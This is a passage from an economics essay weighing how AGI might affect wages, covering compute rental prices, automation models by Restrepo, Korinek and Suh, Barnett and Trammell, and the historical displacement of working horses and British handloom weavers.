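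The rental market for AI chips gives some evidence about which limit matters more, AI's abilities or the supply of compute. Compute was scarce for much of 2026, whereas chips would sit idle and rents would be low if firms were waiting only for better AI. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius, which rents out computing power, raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1. In mid-October, the H100, an older Nvidia chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and was advertised at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

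By late November the market was less tight, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Among newer chips, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% in a week and the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These prices are imperfect evidence, because AI companies also rent chips to train new models, and that demand could keep chips expensive even if no worker's job depended on them. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with some tasks limited by how good AI is and others by compute.

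### Does the compute needed to replace a person stop falling?

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to replace a person eventually settles at some level. At the moment it seems to be falling fast.

Thompson and colleagues use data showing that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, or about threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates a higher rate, with developers needing about a sixth as much training compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

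The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual improvement from 2023 to 2025, based on how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for weak algorithms with huge amounts of compute, so that beating these inefficient models looks like rapid progress. The objection is fair, and the sixfold figure seems safer to use.

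There is little sign that AI progress is slowing. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

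The Epoch and MIRI figures measure the compute needed to train a model, while *α* is the compute needed to run one to do a person's job. The two often fall together, since a more efficient model usually takes less compute to run, but developers can also get better results by using more compute on each answer.

A falling *α* doesn't necessarily lower wages, because rents change too. Suppose the systems become six times better at both lessons and reports. The teacher's four lessons then free only a sixth as much compute, which would cut the teacher's $2 to 33 cents if rents stayed the same. But each unit of compute also produces six times as many packages, so the two effects cancel out and the teacher still earns two packages a day.

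Uneven progress is what hurts the teacher. The table shows the result of a sixfold improvement in the economy with 400 systems.

| What improves sixfold | Teacher's daily pay, in packages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Lessons and reports | 2 |
| Reports only | 3.4 |
| Lessons only | 0.57 |

If machines kept improving only at lessons, the teacher would eventually switch to writing reports for half a package a day. People's pay therefore depends on the task at which machines are improving most slowly, provided people can move to that task, which a 50-year-old teacher may not be able to do.

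So continued progress doesn't by itself drive pay to zero, but it does rule out the stable long-run wage in Restrepo's model. Pay would keep changing as progress moved from one field to another, and workers would have to guess which skills it would affect next.

### How quickly would the labor share fall?

Restrepo's results describe where the economy ends up, but he doesn't say when it gets there. He cites estimates that a human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers.

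Suppose AI could already do everything, and replacing a person took as much compute as their brain uses. Labor's share of income would fall to half when machines had as much compute as all human brains combined, and to 1% when they had 99 times as much.

| Growth of compute | Years until labor share is half | Years until it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 16–23 | 23–30 |
| 30% a year | 43–61 | 61–78 |
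| 10% a year | 118–167 | 167–215 |

Restrepo's starting figure for the world's compute is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google's AI systems in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so those chips alone provide about twice Restrepo's world total. Starting with ten times as much compute would bring the dates in the top row forward by about three years and those in the bottom row by about 24.

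Machines may also need much less compute than a brain uses. Matching a brain's compute would take between 10 and 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost $27 to $2,740 an hour at October's rental price. Anyone whose work took that much compute to replace could still earn a normal wage or far more. But AI can already draft a letter in seconds, and the cap on pay for work like that is far lower.

Thompson and colleagues think compute may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, doubling compute means doubling spending. If AI stays too expensive for most tasks, investors may have little reason to build more, and compute could level off. People would then keep some bottleneck work.

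One of their examples is out of date. In 2025 the best AI scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62%. Later models have scored far higher, but the wider point about chips doesn't depend on that example.

Slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute, partly because researchers need compute for experiments. In this model, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute. Restrepo, by contrast, treats growth in compute and algorithmic progress as independent.

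Benzell gives a better than 90% chance that the labor share falls a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He gives less than a 10% chance that it falls below 1%. The table suggests that the share would stay above 1% only if compute grows slowly or there is work that machines can't do at any price. Benzell relies mainly on work that by definition requires a human, such as a priest's part in a religious ceremony.

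### What the model leaves out

Restrepo argues that workers as a group gain from AGI, but his baseline is an economy with no AI. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from a transition that starts with today's partial automation. For example, the teachers whose pay fell from four packages to two lost half their income, though they still earn far more than the 0.44 packages they would have earned without machines.

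Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns to scale, since a shortage of rare earth minerals might limit output however much compute there is. People's tastes change as they get richer, and they value some goods mainly because other people can't have them. In Restrepo's model, workers earn exactly what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that this might stop being true if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

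Benzell points out that people are productive partly because employers and governments invest in their tools and training. If that money earns more when spent on AI, people may end up with worse equipment and less education, and their work would then be worth less than in the model.

The model's main equation also adds human work to machine work as if combining them took no resources. Fradkin doubts that a person could contribute anything useful to a fully automated chip factory. In the example, the teacher saves the system 4% of a day. If finding the teacher, instructing them and checking their lessons takes the system 5% of a day, nobody would employ the teacher even for free.

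## How low could wages fall?

In Restrepo's model, a person's pay settles at the value of the compute needed to replace them. The model treats compute and human labor as the only scarce inputs. But people also need tools, buildings, land and energy to work, and machines use the same things. If machines push up the price of these inputs, wages could fall well below today's level, perhaps below what a person needs to live on.

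### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year as computing improves. The tasks are very small, so teaching an economics class includes several, such as planning a lecture, recalling a theory and reading students' faces. Korinek and Suh leave out new tasks because they think new jobs only recombine small tasks that people already did.

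The model economy needs every task and can't easily substitute one for another. In tasks that machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 400 machines. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those gets about 6.7 machines, while each of the other 40 gets only 2.5 workers. The tasks that only people can do limit output, so an extra worker is worth much more than an extra machine.

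If machines can do 80 tasks, every task gets either five machines or five workers, and the two are worth the same. Beyond that point, the human tasks have more workers than they need. Some people move to tasks that machines can also do, where a person earns only what a machine earns. Labor therefore stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. In this example, it happens while a fifth of all tasks are still beyond any machine.

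Adding machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to how fast automation advances. The table uses the starting values from Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which each worker has 4.6 units of capital and machines can already do 61% of tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital doesn't grow (start = 100) | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 |
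|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 1× |
| 70% | 83 | 1.2× |
| 80% | 44 | 1.8× |
| 90% | 36 | 3.5× |
| 99% | 36 | 36× |
| 100% | 36 | no amount is enough |

If the share of tasks machines can do rises from 90% to 99%, keeping wages from falling takes about ten times as much capital, because people crowd into a tenth as many tasks. At 100%, more capital doesn't help workers at all, because an extra machine makes a worker more valuable only if the worker can do something the machine can't.

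With capital fixed, automation lowers wages from the first step in this table, so this economy starts past the level of automation at which wages peak. Autor and Kausik place today's rich countries below that level.

### Is there a hardest task?

The brain can only do so much computation, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If so, machines will eventually pass it, and wages will collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks will always remain for people, and wages will depend on how fast machines learn those tasks.

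Suppose machines learn a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the capital stock can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines learn more than 18% of the remaining tasks a year, wages fall to the floor. At any slower pace, wages grow forever, and they grow fastest when machines learn 9% a year. The exact rates mean little, because the 18% figure assumes that only capital limits output, and no country has sustained growth that fast. But the model shows that automation can be too slow for workers as well as too fast.

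*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly concludes that labor income can survive even as the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, as long as technology makes workers productive enough or capital grows fast enough.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | What machines learn | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
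| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

In each collapse, the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.40 to 0.50 units of output. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. In the bout of automation, enough capital eventually accumulates to make labor scarce again, and the wage recovers. A crash in wages therefore wouldn't prove that human work was finished.

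These are average wages. If workers differ in the most complex task they can do, machines overtake them one group at a time, and a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. Korinek and Suh also consider a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government would step in around year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

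### Competing with machines for land

People can invest their savings in more machines, but they can't add much land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this could eventually leave people unable to live on their wages.

Suppose firms produce with land and effective labor, which means people plus the machines that can replace them, along with their equipment. If land always earns the same share of income, the wage changes by a factor of

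*T* / *N*^*c*,

where *T* is the improvement in technology, *N* is the growth in effective labor and *c* is land's share of income. If effective labor grows a thousandfold and technology stands still, the wage halves when land earns 10% of income. When land earns 30%, only about an eighth of the wage is left.

Better technology could make up for this. If effective labor doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years. Technology would then have to improve by about 7% a year to keep wages level in the 10% case, and by about 23% a year in the 30% case.

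That would keep wages level on average, but a day's pay would buy only a thousandth as much land as before, because the price of land rises along with total output. This is true whatever land's share of income, and general improvements in technology don't change it because they raise wages and rents equally. If a worker could once rent enough farmland to feed 200 people, they could now rent enough to feed a fifth of one person. They could feed themselves only if farms grew much more food per acre, or if the machines used land that nobody farms. Using unfarmed land is quite plausible, since data centers can run in deserts, though they would still compete with households for energy.

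When wages fell below subsistence in the past, the population shrank, with terrible suffering, until labor was scarce enough for wages to recover. AGI would remove this correction, because machines could replace the missing workers as long as their work earned enough to cover their energy costs. An AGI system that never tires might need less energy for a job than a person does. Wages could then settle below the cost of keeping a person alive, as the earnings of horses once fell below the cost of their upkeep.

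Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages high for many years after AGI, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages depend on land and energy.

He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument about physical limits can't support either number, because it would be just as valid if the limits were 10,000 years away. The 20-year figure must rest mostly on his other argument, that companies may be able to add AI workers much faster than factories, roads and power lines. Compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project. The 20-year figure is therefore a guess about the speed of construction, which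 AI could also increase.

Land could also become more expensive even if machines use none of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that automation raises the price of a fixed resource only when people spend less in total on the automated goods. Suppose every household spends $40,000 a year on things AI can make and $20,000 on land. If AI makes those things so cheap that each household spends only $10,000 on them, it has $50,000 left to bid for the same land, and rents rise to two and a half times their old level. If households instead buy so much more that they spend $45,000 on them, they have $15,000 left for land, and rents fall by a quarter.

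Barnett's forecast is about wages and not about welfare. People could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity.

### Could people work without AGI?

Restrepo offers a proof that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before. With constant returns to scale, a small group would produce as much per person as the whole economy used to. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers were adding, which is their wages. If those wages were lower than what the zone could produce, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so wages must be at least as high as before.

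In the earlier example with reports and lessons, people each produced 0.44 packages without machines and earned two with them, so nobody would want to move to the zone. But if AGI had pushed pay down to 0.3 packages, any employer could have set up a zone and hired everyone for 0.4.

Even if its assumptions hold, the proof covers only the total paid to all workers, so some can lose while others gain. It compares that total with what workers would be paid in an economy without AI, not with what they are paid today.

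The bigger problem is that people in the zone need land. Suppose a worker with one acre used to produce $100 a day, of which $70 was wages and $30 was rent. After a thousandfold rise in effective labor, with land earning 30% of income, the wage is about $9 a day and the acre rents for about $3,780 a day. A worker who took an acre into the zone would still produce $100 a day, but would have to outbid machine owners for the land. The claim that the economy gives up only the worker's wages is therefore wrong, because it also gives up the land.

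Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production depends on other finite resources. One of his two answers is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Wages wouldn't fall if that supply grew as fast as the machines, so the outcome depends on another race like the one between automation and capital. Energy supply could plausibly grow quickly, but it is harder to see how usable land could grow a thousandfold. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's results hold in full only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labor.

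Restrepo's other answer, that wages and rents together must still rise, is correct. In the example they go from $100 to almost $3,800. He adds that people own land just as they own their labor. That is true of people as a group, but someone who owns no land and rents a home earns only the $9 in wages and pays the higher rent.

The same reasoning explains how wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which has no land and has constant returns to scale. At the start, each worker produces 2.14 units of output using 4.6 units of capital, which cost 0.16 each, so the worker keeps 1.40. After full automation, a unit of capital can earn 0.50 without workers. Giving each worker the same 4.6 units would then cost 2.30, which is more than the worker would produce.

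If markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant, better technology can lower the average wage only by raising the price of something else that workers use. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by the economists Caselli and Manning, that new technology can't lower the average wage if savers supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

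### Why theory doesn't settle the direction

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, looks at what economic theory alone implies about wages when machines can produce everything and capital becomes very plentiful. The answer depends on whether people still make machines slightly more productive or are interchangeable with them, and on returns to scale, which is how much output grows when both labor and capital double.

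| If labor and capital double, output | People still add something to machines | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | unclear |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Doubling the number of workers and machines less than doubles output if land or another fixed factor holds it back, which is Barnett's case. Trammell thinks this effect is weak for now, since natural resources earn a fairly small share of income. It could become much stronger in an economy with a thousand times as many workers and machines.

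Under constant returns, wages could rise or fall. This is less intuitive, because many people expect that a robot able to do their job for the price of some electricity must ruin them. Trammell compares robots to extra people. If the population and the capital stock both double, each person has as much equipment as before and wages don't change. If robots take a lot of capital to build, most of the extra wealth goes into equipment that people can also use, and wages rise. If robots are cheap to build, wages fall.

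For the same reason, Trammell also rejects the specific wage floor in Korinek and Suh's model. To get a number, they had to choose how to extend today's economy to one with full automation, and he argues that an equally reasonable choice could put the floor almost anywhere. He reports that Korinek agreed the choice had no particular justification. The fall of almost two thirds therefore illustrates how a collapse would work but is not an estimate of its size.

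Even the favorable entries in the table assume that all capital is alike. Suppose a worker with *k* units of tools produces $20 × √*k* a day, and owners can put the same capital into robots that work alone. If robots earn $1 a day per unit of capital, owners provide 100 units of tools to each worker, who produces $200 and keeps $100 after paying for the tools. If robots improve and earn $2, owners provide only 25 units to each worker, and the wage falls to $50. If workers also become twice as productive with their tools, owners again provide 100 units to each, and the wage rises to $200. So wages depend on whether technology improves robots faster than it improves tools for people.

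Workers aren't all alike either. Those whose skills go well with machines may gain while others lose, even when average pay goes up.

Barnett replied to Trammell that the conditions under which wages fall were almost exactly those in his own article. Trammell agreed but declined to say how likely those conditions are. He added that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett overall, because capital could move from tools to robots even if land never runs short.

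In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks in the US economy by 2030. With the same technology, the effect on wages depends on how readily the supply of capital grows. If savers increase the capital stock by only 1% for each 1% rise in its return, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI. If they increase it by 3%, the average wage is 9.7% higher. If capital is available without limit at the old return, the wage is 30.1% higher.

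Wages in the middle case also vary widely by occupation. People in office, sales, professional and management jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and everyone else earns 33.6% more. The scenario leaves out rapid progress in robots, which could lower wages for electricians and builders too.

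## Why did horses lose their work?

Horses are a precedent for pay falling below the cost of survival. They hauled and plowed for centuries, but within about forty years of the first small tractors, their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Economists still disagree about whether this could happen to people. The comparison is hard to judge because new machines gave horses more work for most of the century before the tractor.

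### A century of rising demand

Britain had far more horses at the end of the 19th century than at the start, although steam had by then taken over its factories and long-distance transport. *Changes through the ages* (Austen, 2024) puts the number in late Victorian times at more than three million. Only about a third worked on farms. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 940,000 farm horses in 1871, 1,089,000 in 1901 and 784,000 in 1931. Most of the others moved goods and people around towns, and they disappeared faster than farm horses did. By 1924 fewer than two million horses of any kind were still at work.

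American sources put the peak number of horses anywhere from 21 million to 27 million because they count different animals. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, says horses on farms peaked at 21.4 million in 1915. If we include mules, which did much of the same work in the South, the yearly estimates peak at 26.7 million in 1918. Adding the animals in cities and mines brings the total to about 27.5 million for 1910 and 27.3 million for 1920, according to census counts in *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin.

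The best series for the whole period is the farm census of horses and mules in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, which runs from 1840 to 1959. It shows 4.3 million animals in 1840, 12.2 million in 1880 and a peak of 25.2 million in 1920. The United States had about one farm horse or mule for every four people in both 1840 and 1910.

Several of the century's main inventions made horses more useful. A horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much weight as one pulling a cart, so a canal had to carry about 50 times as much freight as the road it replaced to need as many horses. It isn't clear that traffic on any route grew that much, but cheaper transport increased trade, and the total number of horses kept growing.

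Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them on short ones. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 the new railway had left only one. But more passengers and freight were traveling, and they still had to get to and from the stations. In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Farm machinery also created work for horses at first. The historian David Edgerton (2008) points out that American farming was highly mechanized at the start of the 20th century, but horses supplied the power. Steam engines could plow, but they were too heavy for most ground. A farmer who bought a mower or a grain drill needed animals to pull it.

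### From plowing to everything else

The first commercial gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902 and were hardly better than the steam engines. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) describes machines of 10 to 15 tons that could only thresh grain and plow hard, dry ground. American farmers were using about 1,000 of them in 1910.

Manufacturers then removed the limitations one at a time. The Fordson of 1917 was small, and in 1922 Henry Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. But it couldn't weed a field of growing corn without crushing the plants, so farmers who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall, which came out in 1924, had high ground clearance and small front wheels that fitted between the rows. It could also power the machines it towed. Rubber tires arrived in 1932 and let tractors haul loads, another job farmers had still needed horses for. By 1938, 95% of new American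 tractors had rubber tires.

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, trace how quickly farms adopted the tractor. The table shows their figures alongside the census count of animals.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23.1% | 65% |
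| 1950 | 7.6 million | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 72.3% | 97% (1960) |

Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses. In 1940 more than three quarters of farms had no tractor, but tractors already supplied most of the power because large farms had bought them first. About four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, which could reasonably have suggested that the two worked best together. Tractor makers had said much the same in 1915, when one sales booklet promised that there would always be light jobs for horses.

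The number of horses was a late sign that they were losing their work. In 1925 American farms still had 22 million horses and mules, but horses made up only 15% to 30% of new investment in pulling power. Breeders had seen the change coming. The price of a grown horse had fallen relative to the cost of raising one, and Olmstead and Rhode find that each lasting 10% fall in that ratio cut the proportion of colts by 7% to 9%. By 1931 breeders were producing about half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Most of the early decline happened because farmers didn't replace old horses. Similarly, the companies in Anthropic's interviews described less hiring and few layoffs.

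*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day of work in 1956, but two thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. The animals mostly pulled planters and cultivators on small farms, many of them in the South, where labor was cheap and fields of cotton or tobacco were too small to justify a tractor. Counting the farms that used horses would have made it seem that the animals still did much more work than they did.

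### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors made feed much cheaper, which complicates the common summary that a horse's work stopped paying for its feed. Farm animals had been eating the crops from about 22% of all harvested land, and each horse that a tractor replaced freed about three acres. The real price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930.

The real price of horses also fell, to less than half its 1915 level by 1925. This slowed the spread of tractors, most of all in the South. In the states from Kentucky to Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but tractors elsewhere had already halved the price of a horse there in five years. Some Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South, partly to get them off the local market. As the cost rule predicts, the fall in price let horses keep some of their work for a while.

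Cheaper feed couldn't keep horses in work forever because feed was only one of the costs. Suppose a horse does work worth $100 a year, its feed costs $50, and its shelter, harness, veterinary care and the farmer's time cost $40. The farmer gains $10 by keeping it. Tractors then halve the cost of feed, but they also cut the value of the horse's work to $60, the price of having a tractor do the same job. The horse now costs $65 and earns $60. If feed were its only cost, it would still be worth keeping, because it would earn $60 on $25 of feed.

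The farmer's time was a large part of the cost of keeping horses. Olmstead and Rhode cite a USDA estimate that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. Tractors needed repairs but, unlike horses, didn't need feeding on days they weren't working.

Horses also took more of the farmer's time in the field. Suppose a farmer can plow a field in two hours with a tractor or eight hours with a team, his time is worth $1 an hour, and running the tractor costs $4. Plowing the field then costs $6 with the tractor and $8 with horses, even if the horses are free. People could end up in the same position, like the teacher in the earlier example who took up more of the AI system's time than their lessons saved.

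Horses lost their work even though tractors used no cropland and freed a great deal of it. If people had to compete with machines for land, as in Barnett's scenario, they would be worse off than horses were in this respect.

Many farmers kept old horses out of affection after buying a tractor, and in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. By 1956 that figure was 49%, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

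Horses kept the work that people specifically want a horse for, such as racing and riding. American horse numbers even recovered from a low point that Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates to the 1970s. A national survey in 1999 counted 5.3 million horses and related animals, about a fifth of the 1920 total, and Olmstead and Rhode note that owners kept almost all of them for recreation. Owners pay for most of these horses out of other income.

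### Leontief's analogy

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used horses to illustrate what he expected new technology to do to workers. Horses were still indispensable to farming, transport and war in 1910, after decades of rapid invention, but by 1960 they were obsolete in all three. His warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10%. But unemployment has mostly been far lower since then, and the typical worker's real pay hasn't fallen.

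Many economists therefore treat the analogy as a failed prediction, but the history of horses makes this a weak reason to dismiss it. Anyone who predicted the end of the working horse in 1830, when the railway ruined the Liverpool coaches, would have been wrong for more than seventy years. Demand for horses grew as long as each machine took over some of their tasks and left others that became more valuable. It collapsed when a single kind of engine could do nearly all of those tasks. No one could have known from the earlier false alarms whether the next machine would be that general.

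The analogy doesn't show that AI will be that general either, but it is evidence that economics doesn't guarantee continued demand for a worker, and that comparative advantage wasn't enough to keep horses in work.

### What people have that horses lacked

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses because one engine replaced about the same number of horses in every task. AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so he expects people to specialize in tasks where the gap is small.

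The tractor's history doesn't support the contrast. In 1920 a tractor could replace many horses on a dry wheat field but none in a field of growing corn. The gaps closed because manufacturers worked on the tasks that still needed a horse. AI's uneven abilities today may likewise be a stage in its development. Tabarrok accepts part of this, and says his argument would weaken if robots improved quickly while AI's intelligence stagnated.

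He also argues that horses couldn't use technology or capital, while people can. This is only half right, because barges, mowers and grain drills all made horses more productive. Owners eventually stopped investing in such equipment. According to Csorba, the number of horse-drawn mowers on American farms fell from 2.6 million in 1941 to 355,000 in 1956, while tractor-drawn mowers increased from 314,000 to 2.1 million. Owners may similarly stop buying tools for people if the same money earns more in robots, as in the previous section's example. The real difference is that people, unlike horses, can learn to use new tools such as the tractor.

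The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, argues that some of the money machines save buyers will go to human workers. In 1929 most American consumer spending went to physical goods. About two thirds now goes to services, which pay a larger fraction of their revenue to workers. He cites research that attributes over three quarters of this kind of shift to rising incomes and less than a quarter to changing prices. If that holds, people will buy more services as AI makes them richer, even if AI makes goods much cheaper. He writes that horses "had no equivalent destination" for the money that tractors saved.

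Savings from machines created little work for horses after 1920. Steckel and White estimate that farm mechanization was worth 8% of US national output in 1954, and hardly any of that gain can have gone to hiring horses. Earlier, savings from canals and railways had paid for more trade, which needed more horse-drawn carts. Horses lost that work once engines could do it too. Albrecht's evidence about services comes from a period when machines did few services well, so it doesn't show whether people will lose service work in the same way.

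Albrecht also defines collapse narrowly, as a world where no dollar anyone spends pays for human work at any stage of production. By that definition, horses' work hasn't collapsed, because people still pay for riding lessons. His argument makes zero demand for human work look very unlikely, and he calculates a small minimum share of income that labor would keep under extreme assumptions. But a world where a few performers and carers were well paid and nobody else had work wouldn't count as a collapse either.

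So spending protects wages only when buyers choose things that people make, while owning the machines protects income whatever they buy. In the earlier economy with 100 people and 400 AI systems, output was 20,200 packages a day and each person earned two from their work. If everyone owned four systems, each person would receive 202 packages a day, but their wage would still be two. If one person owned all the systems, the other 99 would each live on two packages a day. Tabarrok's point that humans own AI is therefore a reason for optimism about people as a group, but not about those who own nothing.

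People can also vote. They can support laws that reserve work for humans, which protect the wages of those who do it, or taxes and public payments, which protect income without providing jobs. Tabarrok expects legal barriers in some industries, though his argument doesn't depend on them. Horses had only their breeders and dealers to speak for them. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying tractors. Workers are much better able to defend their interests, unless the owners of AI come to dominate politics, as Thompson and colleagues fear.

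Of all these differences, the ability to learn new work has protected wages most directly. The tractor is a test of this, because it displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had cut the need for farm labor by at least 1.7 million workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Those workers eventually found jobs in factories and services, while the horses had no other work to move to. The shift took a long time, and Steckel and White describe how farm wages stayed well below wages elsewhere for years, even for people with similar education. The workers could move because other industries still had plenty of tasks that machines couldn't do.

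## What happened to the handloom weavers?

Machines also displaced Britain's handloom weavers, who wove cloth by hand, usually at home. They had fewer good jobs to move to than the American farm workers displaced by tractors a century later. The number of weavers kept rising for almost two decades after their pay began to collapse, and the trade took another forty years to disappear.

### Cheap yarn and the boom in weaving

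Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

Weaving became the bottleneck, like the second task in the O-ring example, because merchants had plenty of cheap yarn and too few people to weave it. The number of cotton weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 164,000 in 1801, and many of the newcomers had been spinners. *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (Chapman, 1904) quotes a manufacturer who remembered families turning barns and cart-houses into loom-shops. Around 1793, some muslin weavers wore top boots and ruffled shirts and carried canes when they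 delivered their cloth. By some accounts, weavers in these years earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but they stopped once weaving offered jobs to the people the machines replaced. Many economists of the time concluded that machinery would always lead to new jobs for the workers it replaced.

### Pay fell long before the jobs did

The table shows the number of weavers and the number of power looms, which ran on water or steam in factories. Pay is in old pence, 12 to the shilling. The figures come from Acemoglu and Johnson, who take most of them from a 1910 statistical study. A dash means they give no figure.

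| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton factory workers | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | almost none | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | very few | 90,000 | 240 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | 107,000 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 126,000 | 99 pence |
| 1831 | 240,000 | – | 187,000 | 75 pence (1830) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 | 208,000 | – |
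| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – |

Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. By 1820 they were about a quarter of their level in the best years. Over the same period, the trade gained 56,000 people.

A parliamentary committee found that a handloom weaver's weekly pay bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat between 1797 and 1804. It bought little more than 100 pounds between 1818 and 1825, and 83 pounds after 1825.

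Weavers also had to maintain their looms, and those costs hardly fell. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and spent about 5 on loom repairs, rent and similar costs. By 1833 such a family earned 12 shillings and spent more than 4 on these costs. Earnings fell by 77%, but the money left for food and clothing fell by 83%.

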